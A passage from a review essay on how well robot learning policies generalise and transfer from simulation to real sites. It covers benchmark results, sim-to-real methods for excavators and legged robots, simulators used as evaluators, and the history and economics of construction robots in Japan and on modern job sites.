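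| GEN-1, three simple tasks | Task and robot body | About 1 hour of robot data | 99% |
| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | Task | One demonstration | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, the same tasks | Task | 5 minutes of data | 83% |

In every row, the company that built the model ran the test. The figures may still be accurate, but a company chooses which tasks to report, when the robot is ready and how long to spend on the instructions. These tests are most useful for comparing versions of one model under the same conditions, as with GEN-0 and GEN-1. Comparing rates between companies means little because the tasks differ.

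### Checks from outside the companies

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review of the state of robotics for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated the best available robot on 14 tasks.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking varied warehouse goods, underwater inspection |
| In pilot use | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
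| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables in a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

They concluded that transfer is the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot trained on one task in one setting. They made an exception for laundry and tidying, where Physical Intelligence had shown transfer to new homes and objects. Even there, they considered harder kinds of transfer unsolved, such as working with an unfamiliar appliance or a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty.

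Rivière and Denain's comparison with warehouses explains how robots can succeed despite variety. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A warehouse can use a robot that transfers poorly because the layout is stable, the work is always picking or placing, and the company can design the whole area around the machine. Rivière and Denain argue that this does not extend to construction sites, which are unstructured and keep changing.

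Rivière and Denain ran no robots, and much of their evidence is company demonstrations, though they discounted unsupported claims. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on each test task matched or beat models trained only on that task in nearly every case. The number of attempts makes this stronger evidence than most that pretraining helps. But the pretrained model was also trained on each test task, so the main result doesn't show how well a robot does a task it wasn't trained on.

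Outsiders sometimes set the tasks and leave the testing to the company. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted a "Robot Olympics" of difficult household tasks. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks, according to Rivière and Denain. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the challenge's creator says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, which the company's robots lacked. This weakens the argument that robots cannot learn such skills from images, although a sense of touch could still improve considerably on a 52% success rate.

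RoboArena comes closer to independent testing. Volunteers run pairs of policies against each other, and the results feed a ranking like those of chess players, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. In the standard chess formula, a policy with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Pairwise tests are economical when each trial needs a real robot, and it is harder to tune a policy to tasks that many different people supply. However, a ranking only shows which policy is better. If one policy completes 10% of jobs and another 5%, the first will rank higher and still be useless to a contractor.

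The system is also open to manipulation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as testers but often did not complete their assigned evaluations. A team that dropped the trials its own policy was losing would raise its rating without improving the robot.

### How much performance drops when conditions change

Controlled comparisons measure the loss directly, by testing the same policy in familiar and altered conditions. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *World Pilot*, trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each of stacking blocks, folding a towel, putting fruit on a plate and fitting a lid. They tested every policy 20 times in the training conditions and 20 times in each of two altered versions of the task, such as blocks of another colour or a taller stack. Averaged over the four tasks, the results were:

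| Policy | Familiar conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| ABot-M0 | 60% | 19% |
| Cosmos Policy | 60% | 20% |
| World Pilot | 81% | 66% |

When conditions changed, the success rates of the three existing policies fell by about two-thirds or more, while that of World Pilot, the researchers' own method, fell by less than a fifth. World Pilot adds predictions of how the scene will change, made by a model trained on video, much as π0.7 uses images of the next few seconds. The researchers have an interest in their own method's success, and the rival policies might have done better with more careful tuning. π0.5 scored low even in familiar conditions, which is possibly a sign of this.

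All four policies also learned each task from one set of conditions, the same situation in which Sunday's robot without general data fell from 96% to 14%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a robot trains for a job on one site and then moves to another, but not how well π0.5 would do after training in many places.

Simulation allows far more trials. LIBERO is a set of simulated handling tasks, and LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variations of them that alter the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions. Models trained only on the original tasks can perform almost equally well on them and differ widely on the variations. Lin, Cui and colleagues compiled scores in which UniVLA, π0 and π0.5 all reached between 94% and 97% on the original tasks, but 43%, 54% and 77% on the variations.

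### Whether transfer is still the bottleneck

Results since February weaken Epoch AI's conclusion as it applies to simple household chores. Rivière and Denain wrote that developers rarely demonstrate transfer. A few months later, the robotics company Sunday reported 785 attempts in new homes, and Generalist taught robots ten tasks from one demonstration each. The air fryer trials also provide early evidence on unfamiliar appliances, which the review listed as an open problem, although the robot needed coaching to do the task well.

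The verdict holds up better for work that is new each time. In Generalist's tests, an hour of robot data gave 99% success, five minutes gave 83% and one demonstration gave 59%. The tasks and models differed, so the figures do not form a curve, but they suggest that reliability still depends on preparation. A factory can spend an hour collecting data, but someone doing a one-off repair usually has to accept the lower success rates that come with less data.

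None of these tests combined the main difficulties of a worksite. ACT-2 was tested in new homes, but on a chore it had practised, while GEN-1.5 was tested on new tasks that lasted seconds. A repair in an unfamiliar house combines a new place with an unexpected fault, and it may require millimetre precision and irreversible cuts. Testing a robot on such repairs would require outsiders to choose the houses and faults after the developer had stopped changing the model, and to count every attempt.

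## Training in simulation and working on a real site

In simulation, a robot can fail at a repair a million times without breaking anything, and an engineer can give it a different house each time. Moving the learned skill to a real machine, known as sim-to-real transfer, works well for walking and has begun to work for digging. It works less well when success depends on how surfaces press, rub and break, as it does in much building work.

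### The steps from simulator to machine

Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, taught a 12-ton excavator to lift boulders with an ordinary digging bucket. They first built a simulator containing the machine's joints, 3D scans of 50 rocks, and a formula for how strongly soil resists a bucket.

Next came domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator at random between attempts so that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it. They varied the size, mass and friction of the rocks, the properties of the soil, and the delay between a command and the machine's response, which ranged from zero to 1.2 seconds. Training then maximises

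E_{ξ∼P} [ Σ γᵗrₜ ],

which is the usual sum of rewards, averaged over simulator settings ξ that engineers draw from a range P. The method spread after 2017, when researchers trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures and found that it worked on real ones. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges automatically to train a robot hand that could turn a Rubik's cube.

The policy then trained by trial and reward in many copies of the simulation at once, for a total of about eight years of simulated time. The training followed a sequence of stages, called a curriculum, that began with a rock lying directly in front of the bucket in soft soil. Whenever the policy succeeded in more than 80% of its last thousand attempts, the simulator moved it to a harder stage, with varied soil or a more distant rock.

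A policy trained on varied conditions can still adapt to each one, because it can detect which condition it is in. The excavator's policy receives the forces at its joints, which rise in hard ground. On the real machine, it dragged the bucket along a path about 40% longer in hard soil than in soft soil, without being given the soil type. It also receives its recent turning commands, from which it can infer the delay.

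Many developers train two policies, a teacher and a student. They first train the teacher using facts that a simulator can provide but a real robot can only estimate, such as how slippery the ground is. These facts make learning easier. They then train the student to choose the same actions using only what the robot's own sensors would provide. In *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), a four-legged robot trained this way crossed indoor obstacle courses and difficult outdoor terrain. Its student learned partly by DAgger, with the teacher supplying the corrections that a human expert would have to give on a real job.

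The student can copy a decision only if its sensors provide the information the decision depends on. A teacher whose input shows that a screw has seized might apply oil before turning it. A student whose sensors show an ordinary screw head cannot do the same until it has tried to turn the screw.

### Matching the simulator to a real place

System identification is a way of finding the right simulator settings instead of spreading them over a range. Engineers move the real machine, record its position x at each moment t, and choose the settings ξ that minimise

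Σₜ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; ξ)‖².

*Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) describes how engineers trained a model of a ground-levelling excavator's hydraulic actuators on measurements from the real machine. Fitting a model to measurements helps only if some setting of the model can reproduce the real behaviour. According to *TDC* (2026), a paper on tasks that depend on contact forces, simplified contact models cannot fully capture real contact, so the best-fitting setting may still be wrong.

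A newer practice is to reconstruct a particular place in simulation. Software turns photographs or scans into a 3D model, and engineers give its objects mass and friction. A robot could then, in principle, scan a cellar on arrival and practise in the copy before touching a pipe. In a proof of concept with one policy, *GaussGym* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs from camera images in simulated scenes reconstructed this way. The policy then worked on a real robot without further training.

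Reconstruction reproduces how objects look and their shape better than how they behave when they touch. *ConCent* (2026) argues that most reconstruction systems leave out the fine contact geometry that determines whether a part goes in. A scan also captures only the surface of a wall, and many of an electrician's problems are behind it.

### Why walking transfers better than fitting parts together

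Walking policies often work on real robots on the first attempt. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid robot climbed stairs in every simulated attempt and in all ten real ones. In *StairMaster* (2026), a four-legged robot climbed hollow stairs in 28 of 30 attempts at a slope of 37° and in 19 of 30 at 55°.

Walking tolerates larger position errors than wiring does. A foot that lands two centimetres off target usually still lands on the stair, but a wire that far off misses its terminal.

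Contact is also simpler to model when a robot walks than when it plugs something in. A walking robot touches hard ground only at its feet, and each foot holds as long as the sideways force on it stays below μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force pressing the foot down. Engineers can cover most floors by randomising μ. A plug may touch its socket along several edges at once, and tiny differences in shape determine whether it slides in or jams.

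Finally, a walking robot can correct its slips. Its joint sensors register a slipping foot within a fraction of a second, and the next step can restore its balance. A robot that drifts off its route can likewise look again and steer back. When a robot bends a wire or strips a screw thread, however, the part stays damaged.

Even walking policies sometimes exploit a simulator's mistakes. *LoComposition* (2026) compares a policy that had also learned to save energy with one that had not. The second handled harder terrain in simulation, but on a real course of two platforms and a ramp it failed all five attempts and often exceeded the robot's operating limits. The energy-saving policy completed four of five.

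### Simulated and real success side by side

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured the loss for handling tasks. Hickok built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and its surroundings, then tested five systems that had never trained on data from the real set-up. Each system worked with the same 45 arrangements of household objects in simulation and on the real arm. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place one next to or between others, or move one in a given direction.

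| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-6.1 Sol) that hands grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

All five did worse on the real arm than in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Part of the loss came from one wrong value in the simulation, the weight of the plastic bin. The real bin was much lighter, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials and in three of nine real ones.

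The gap between simulated and real success can be small. On six tasks that need dexterous handling, *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average gap of 28.5 points with ordinary randomisation, 19.2 when the randomisation ranges adjusted automatically, and 8.3 when a foundation model guided their choice.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) provides the strongest result for simulation. It trained policies on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. Its main policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real attempts to pick up and place objects, with objects and rooms it had never seen. A version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data succeeded in 39.2%. So real data is not always necessary. But picking and placing is a forgiving task. When doors had to be pulled open, the robot grasped the handle in only four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the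 failures.

Simulation can also work for tasks that involve contact. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a soft, flexible arm grasped objects in 73% of simulated attempts and 76% of 21 real ones. It operated a switch in 73% of simulated attempts and 78% of 23 real ones. With so few real attempts, the differences from simulation may be due to chance. A flexible arm gives way when it touches something, which probably makes small errors in the simulated forces matter less.

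Simulators can mishandle even a rigid object resting in a container. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot placing a can in a basket and letting go. The physics engine, the program that calculates forces and collisions, wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. It removed the overlap in a single four-millisecond step, which raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot.

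Such errors affected 40 of one model's 44 failures on five container tasks. With a corrected collision setting, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket in 300 positions with no robot present. PhysX, the benchmark's engine, threw the can out in 91% of them, and MuJoCo, at its default settings, did so in 5%. When two widely used engines give such different results for a can in a basket, there is little reason to trust either one's simulation of a corroded screw until it has been checked against real screws.

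### Learned digging in real soil

Excavators have provided the best test so far of training in simulation for building work. Grütter and colleagues compared their policy with a person who had about 300 hours of excavator experience.

| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the real excavator | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
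| Small rock, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large rock, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 94% | 70% | 83% |

Each field result for a combination of rock and soil comes from ten attempts, so only the overall pattern is reliable. The large rocks were also somewhat bigger in simulation than in the field. The policy nearly matched the operator in soft soil and fell furthest behind with small rocks in hard soil.

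Most of the failures began when the bucket reached a small rock and hid it from the sensors on the cabin. The operator remembered where the rock was, but the tracking software lost it. Other failures happened because soil filled the bucket and left no room for the rock. The simulator used a formula for the force on the bucket and contained no actual soil, so the bucket never filled with it during training.

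*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) does simulate moving soil, as cubes about 20 centimetres wide. The excavator had to dig out partly buried objects over several scoops. A policy trained only on the hardest version, with deeply buried objects, succeeded about 20% of the time after a week of training. When training started with objects on the surface and gradually added soil, the policy's success rate passed 90% within three days.

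The policy also succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in a second simulator with more accurate soil, and on a real 12-ton excavator digging out steel objects. A version trained without the important randomisation succeeded in less than 20% of attempts in these tests. Soil made of such large cubes looks nothing like real ground, but the policy only chose four numbers for each scoop: the starting point's two coordinates, the depth and the length of the drag. Fixed rules turned those into a path for the bucket, and the policy received a new observation before the next scoop. Coarse decisions and repeated observations gave it some of the tolerance that helps walking robots.

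The machine took about 230 seconds per object, compared with 100 for a licensed operator. It moved cautiously because it could not detect during a scoop whether the object had fallen out. On a building site, taking more than twice as long could cancel the saving in wages, although one person might supervise several machines.

Other teams train machines to dig without simulating the soil. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) describes a scaled-down excavator that uses reinforcement learning to control the arm's motion but learned to dig from demonstrations. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* reports that in an earlier attempt, a policy trained without soil forces often failed on the real machine, and it describes successful transfer to ordinary construction machinery as rare. The results with boulders and buried steel objects suggest that such transfer is becoming less rare.

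### Cable, plaster, wet soil, screws and dust

Simulators differ in how well they model the other materials and conditions on a site. Cable is difficult to simulate because it bends along its whole length, and its shape depends on its stiffness and how it was coiled. Hickok's benchmark, like many, includes only rigid objects. The best evidence on simulating flexible objects comes from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), in which a neural network learned to simulate real tasks, including routing a rope. Policies that did well in this simulator also tended to do well in reality. The tests started from situations like those in the training data, so they do not show how well the network would simulate a stiffer cable.

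Plaster breaks in places nobody can predict. Kadokawa and colleagues treat every buried object as rigid and leave materials that deform or break for future work, noting that wood may crack under the bucket. For drilling into old plaster, a simulated wall would also need to contain hidden cracks and gaps before the robot could learn to deal with them.

The evidence is better for soil. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* reports that one terrain simulator reproduces digging forces and soil movement with an error of 10–25%. That may be tolerable, since randomisation often varies soil properties by more. Wet soil sticks to the bucket and gives way under the machine. Kadokawa and colleagues ran their policy in the rain without adjusting it, and it removed the object, but the demonstration covered only one familiar shape.

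The evidence on seized screws is indirect. An engineer can give a simulated screw high friction, but a real one may hold fast or turn suddenly, or its head may break off. The robot needs to learn when to stop turning and try something else, and a simulator can teach that only if it models how the metal fails as well as the friction. *TDC* handles uncertain forces by having its policy choose the direction of the push while a person sets how hard to push. This makes transfer easier, but it leaves the judgement about a rusted screw to the person.

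Dust on a lens resembles the sensor errors that engineers already simulate. In *StairMaster*, the success rate on real stairs dropped sharply when training did not include realistic errors in the depth images. Kadokawa and colleagues shifted the simulated camera by up to 10 centimetres and 10 degrees and added errors to its depth readings. Dust differs from most of these errors because it hides the same patch in every image, so a robot cannot average it away. Engineers could easily add dust to a simulator if they thought of it.

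### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a neural network that predicts a robot's next camera image from the current image and the robot's movement. Trained on video of robots at work, it can replace a physics engine, so nobody has to write equations for rope or sand. The policy receives a generated image and chooses a movement, the model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats.

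World models have become good at ranking policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated the RoboArena tests inside a world model. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The agreement improved with more trials. The whole test took 100 hours of graphics-chip time.

*BWM* (2026) compares six world models as judges of five versions of π0.5. It reports correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 with results from RoboTwin, the physics simulator in which Zhou and colleagues saw cans fly out of baskets. A high correlation may therefore include agreement with RoboTwin's mistakes.

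Hickok cites research in which released world models often predicted success for attempts that had failed. This may be because their training data tends to contain more successes than failures. A policy trained in such a model could learn movements that work only in the model.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how this happens. Three policies trained in rebuilt versions of a learned simulator earned rewards between 3.79 and 5.13 there, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original version. Outside the learned simulators, those three policies fell in every episode, while the one from the original fell in 10%. Fall counts could also mislead, because policies from the two most heavily damaged copies of the simulator never fell but only stood still and ignored every command.

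A world model is attractive for a one-off site because it might learn from video how plaster breaks or cable sags. But it would need video of those things, with a record of what the robot or person was doing at the time. If nobody has filmed a ceiling giving way under a drill, the model will produce a plausible guess.

### Variation that somebody has to supply

Randomisation covers only the variation that somebody thought to include in the training formula's range P, or that real data had already shown. If the real site lies within P, a policy with good sensors can adapt, as the excavator did to hard soil. More random variation will not add a property that is missing from P. Kadokawa and colleagues varied 16 properties of the soil, camera and objects, but their excavator always stood on level ground. They expect that on a slope the bucket's force could also lift the machine or make it slide.

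A much longer list would take more training time, and a policy may fail to learn when too much varies at once. Several newer methods choose the ranges better. Some adjust them after real trials, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes, while others get them from a foundation model or copy a scanned room. All of them still rely on real trials, recorded data or what people already know.

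Simulation is still very useful despite this limit. Demonstrating every combination in the earlier wiring example would take about 44,000 hours, and Grütter and colleagues ran eight simulated years, or about 70,000 hours. A simulator could therefore show a robot every combination of familiar conditions, as long as it correctly calculated how those conditions interact. It could also put the robot in awkward positions that demonstrators rarely reach.

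Training in simulation would help much less with faults that nobody has recorded, such as the causes missing from the electrician's log of repair calls. Those would show up only on real jobs.

### Using simulation as a test

A simulator that is too crude to train a robot may still show which of several robots is best. Researchers often measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

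where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's place in the simulated ranking and its place in the real one. Identical rankings give 1. With five policies, exchanging two neighbours gives 0.9, and rankings in opposite order give −1.

Hickok's simulator ranked its five systems in exactly the same order as the real tests. Other simulators have matched real results less closely. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and compared the results with 1,115 real attempts. The average rank correlations were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. In the real attempts, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in layout, and only REALM reproduced this pattern. A little further training inside REALM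 raised its correlation to 0.875, because the models no longer failed just because the simulator looked unfamiliar, but too much of this training hid their real weaknesses.

SIMPLER did somewhat better in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), which compared it with published real-world results for five models. The agreement corresponds to ranking eight of the ten possible pairs correctly. With only five models, the score changes a good deal if two of them swap places.

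Ranking two policies in the wrong order matters more when their real success rates are far apart. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes automatically, therefore also uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the measure takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these gaps across all policies, so swapping two policies that succeed 50% and 51% of the time adds almost nothing to the score.

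Tests in reconstructed scenes give mixed results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials but 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), the real trials had a clear winner on only two of five tasks, and the simulations had the same winner on one of those two. There are often too few real trials to tell whether the simulator was right.

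A contractor could use a ranking to choose between two robots, but would need an actual success rate to decide whether to use either, and simulators predict that badly. Hickok suggests treating simulated rates as an upper limit. This fits that experiment, except that the soft arm did slightly better in reality than in simulation.

Rates of damage are even harder to predict. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a real robot, counting both completed tasks and violations of safety rules, such as knocking over an object on the way to opening a drawer. Simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for completed tasks and 0.09 for violations. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, but the simulated rate barely predicted the real one. An insurer pricing cover for a robot that drills near water pipes would need the real rate, and would have to get it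 from real jobs.

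## Construction robots on ordinary sites and on sites made regular

Builders have used robots on real sites since the 1980s. These jobs test the machines under conditions that simulators leave out, such as rain, other trades and unpaid bills. But firms chose the sites and decided which figures to publish, so a good result on one project is a poor guide to the next. The cases still show what obstructed the machines and who had to remove the obstructions.

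### Japan's single-task robots

Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, built the first construction robot in 1983, a machine that sprayed fireproofing onto steel frames. The paper *Development of spray robot for fireproof cover work* attributes the choice of task to the repetitive spraying motion, the rock-wool particles in the air and site managers' requests for better conditions. Other contractors followed with machines that each did one job, such as smoothing concrete, welding or inspecting tiles. Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, counts more than a hundred types by the 1990s.

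Bock and Yoshida (2016) report in *Special Issue on Construction and Built Environment* that over 200 construction and building-service robots had been developed since the late 1970s, and that about 10% of them reached the market successfully.

According to Potter, the robots were often very efficient at their own task. But crews spent a long time setting them up and taking them down, and the robots could not reach into narrow spaces in buildings designed without them in mind. Safety rules kept other workers at a distance, which delayed the trades around the robot. Even when the robot finished early, the next trade often became the bottleneck. Better generalisation would have solved only some of these problems. A robot that could start work in an unfamiliar room would need little set-up, but it would still be too wide for a narrow space.

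*Questionnaire on Robotization in Building Work for Chartered Architects*, by Katano, Wakisaka and colleagues, reports a survey from the winter of 1991–92 in which designers at 20 contractors and ten architectural firms rated ten obstacles to using robots on a scale of 1 to 4. "Design and specifications differ from site to site" scored highest, at 3.14, followed by the scarcity of repetitive jobs, at 3.12. The worry that saving labour would not cut costs scored 2.83. These gaps are small, and Katano and colleagues treat all ten obstacles as major. Only 18 of the 143 respondents had used a robot on a project, so most were judging robots without direct experience. Among those with experience, 58% complained of limited capabilities and 17% of higher cost.

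The same designers, answering near the peak of a building boom, ranked the labour shortage as the strongest reason to want robots. By the time the results appeared, the boom had collapsed and contractors hardly noticed a shortage of skilled workers. Some of the demand for robots probably disappeared too, regardless of what the robots could do.

### Factories on top of skyscrapers

From the mid-1980s the contractors tried changing the site to suit the robot. Ueno, writing at Shimizu's research institute, argued in *A Japanese view on the role of automation and robotics* that automation needed prefabricated parts and a workspace sheltered from the weather. Several contractors met both needs with a covered factory on top of a rising tower. Hoists brought up prefabricated columns, floor slabs and façade panels, cranes on rails moved them into position, and robots welded the steel. When a floor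 was finished, jacks raised the factory by one storey. Each storey repeated the one below, so the top of the tower became a structured environment.

*Integrated Automated/Robotic On-site Factories*, a survey of these systems, identifies 30 of them, including six for demolition, and about 60 uses. Potter reports that they cut labour by 20% to 70%, depending on the task. Big Canopy, a system built by the contractor Obayashi, put up a floor with a quarter of the labour a more traditional precast method needed. The savings did not always come from full automation, since in two of the systems a person working by remote control was faster than the automatic mode.

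The trouble was the set-up. Obayashi claimed that another of its systems, ABCS, saved two to three months on a 20-storey building and six months on a 40-storey one. Suppose the saving on a building of n storeys is

a·n − S,

where a is the time saved per storey and S is the time lost to setting up. With 2.5 months saved at 20 storeys and six at 40, a comes to about five days and S to one month, which is also the set-up time that the survey gives for ABCS. The system would then break even at about six storeys. A rival system called MCCS saved no time at all on an eight-storey building. Most buildings are only a few storeys high.

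Cost was a bigger obstacle than time. The contractor Kajima calculated that its system would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which Potter estimates would take at least 20 years. The engineers could make improvements only when another tower was built, so they learned slowly. Shimizu learned even more slowly because it replaced half the crew between projects to train as many people as possible. Publications about the factories stopped appearing in the early 2000s, and in 2021 Potter found no sign that any of the factories were still in use.

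Robots worked well once the site was regular, which supports the view that variation is an obstacle. But the contractors still had to deal with variation when they set up the factory, and each set-up served one building.

### Ten robots on twelve projects

The most useful comparison of later machines with the usual methods comes from graduate students at Stanford University and the University of Lima, who spent nine weeks studying ten robots on twelve projects. On average, the robots halved the amount of work that had to be redone and cut costs by 13%, though only six lowered costs and four raised them. They worked 2.3 times as fast on average, but the average drops to about 1.4 without one machine that marks survey points, which was 10.3 times as fast.

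The table gives six of the machines, by task.

| Task and machine | What varies | How the machine copes | What people still do | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking survey points (CivDot) | Where the points lie, the terrain | Takes points from the digital plan and finds its position by satellite | Supply the plan, step in occasionally | 5.5 hours instead of 57 for 600 points; cost down 84% |
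| Drilling ceilings (Jaibot) | Where the holes go | Takes holes from the digital building model; a surveying instrument fixes its position | Move it from zone to zone, install the hangers | 437 hours of labour instead of 1,840; cost up 6% |
| Finishing drywall (Canvas) | Position and surface of each wall | Maps the wall by laser and senses the force on its tools | Hang the boards; attend to the robot 30% of the time | Twice as fast; cost down 8% |
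| Tying steel bars on a bridge (TyBot) | Where the bars cross | Runs on rails above the deck and finds crossings by camera | Lay the bars, reload wire, tie blocked crossings | Two workers instead of six; cost down 29% |
| Moving soil (SafeAI) | Obstacles, people, ground | Follows a preset path and scans its surroundings | Supervise, one person per machine | Slower than a driver; cost up 13% |
| Scanning rooms (Spot) | Furniture, people, clutter | Repeats a route that a person has walked it through | Lead the first walk | No time saved on a single scan |

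The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size, because contractors and robot companies supplied the data, the students had to fill gaps with assumptions, and the selection favoured promising machines. The marking result, for instance, assumes 600 points on a project that needed 267.

Marking points is the easiest of these tasks because the robot only leaves paint on the ground and meets no resistance. All the variation that matters is in the plan. The same is true of the machines that print floor plans on concrete to show other trades where the walls will go. If the plan is wrong, however, the robot will print the error.

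Drilling by robot can cost nearly the same as drilling by hand. At an Arizona health centre that needed 10,000 holes, workers earned $30 an hour and the Jaibot robot rented for $15,000 a month. On these figures, the robot would have broken even at a wage of about $32. If it had needed none of its 437 hours of human labour, the job would have cost about a sixth less than drilling by hand. The contractor also had the option of setting inserts into the wet concrete, which would have left the robot about 5% of the holes to drill.

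A plan also doesn't show how a material will behave. *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (2025) describes a remotely operated machine that drilled, anchored and bolted at three sites, in ceilings of concrete, gypsum and acrylic. The drilling always worked. The anchors and bolts held in concrete and gypsum but failed in acrylic at every site, because they rely on friction and the acrylic was too smooth. A person controlled the machine throughout, so the failure came from the fixing method.

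The drywall robot was twice as fast mainly because its makers had found a way to apply the joint compound so that it dried sooner. The crew stayed about the same size, and the method wasted 1.5 times as much material. Hanging the boards is a separate job, and Claims Journal (2018) describes a Shimizu robot that lifts ceiling boards with suction cups, uses sensors to place them, and bolts them in. Learned policies are at an earlier stage. In *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (2025), a vision-language-action model picked up a panel in 60% of attempts in one scene and 100% in another after minimal training. A policy trained by reinforcement learning did about as well but took more work to tune.

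Bricks are all the same size, which should suit a robot, but mortar varies. Atibila and colleagues note that masonry robots use laser measurements to correct a brick's position by millimetres but cannot change how they lay when the mortar has the wrong consistency. The Australian machine Hadrian X avoids mortar by laying large blocks with adhesive, while SAM, an American robot, lays long straight runs and leaves the awkward parts, the corners and the finishing of the joints, to a mason.

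TyBot allows the clearest comparison because the students assessed it on two projects. On the bridge, where the bars formed a plain grid, it removed 72% of the bending work. On a data centre in Switzerland, with columns in the way and a more complicated bar layout, it removed 33%. Its maker requires a horizontal grid, spacing within set limits, and at least 900 square metres of deck. Even on the bridge it would have stood idle for most of each week, because the contractor allowed a week per span and the robot must work a shift behind the people who lay the steel.

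Scanning shows a similar contrast. Spot, a four-legged robot, had to scan two occupied floors with about 50 small, cluttered rooms, and only once. It was no quicker than two workers, who could do the job in five days. A drone inspected the roof of a Peruvian warehouse in 20 minutes, compared with eight hours for a person. The owner could then inspect twice a month and catch corrosion early, which cut annual costs by about half. FieldAI, an American company, claims that its software lets scanning robots find their way without a map or a rehearsed route. That would remove the need for a first walk through the site, but a robot would still be worthwhile only if the scan were worth repeating.

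A robot can also save money while being slower than people. Obayashi's automatic carts took 50% longer to move the same amount of material, but they cut the cost per tonne by about 40% because they also worked the night shift. Ducts and pipes did not fit on the carts' pallets, so people still carried those.

Nearly all the machines had an operator close by. *Comparative analysis for robot assisted construction processes* divides such jobs into bringing the robot in, doing the task and taking the robot away, and finds that navigation and calibration recur across robots. If manufacturers standardised those steps, set-up would become cheaper for every machine on the site, even if the machines generalised no better.

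### Digging with an empty cab

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that, until recently, the machines that did best were small ones with a repetitive task. Excavators are changing this. The ground varies in hardness, shape and contents, but small digging errors matter little because the next scoop can take what the last one left. *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (Terenzi and Hutter, 2023) describes an excavator that first maps the site, after which a person chooses the shape of the hole. One program then works out where the machine should stand, a second how to move the soil around it, and a third the path of each scoop. The excavator dug the largest pit documented until then for an autonomous machine of its kind, at about 30 seconds a scoop, which is comparable to a human operator's speed.

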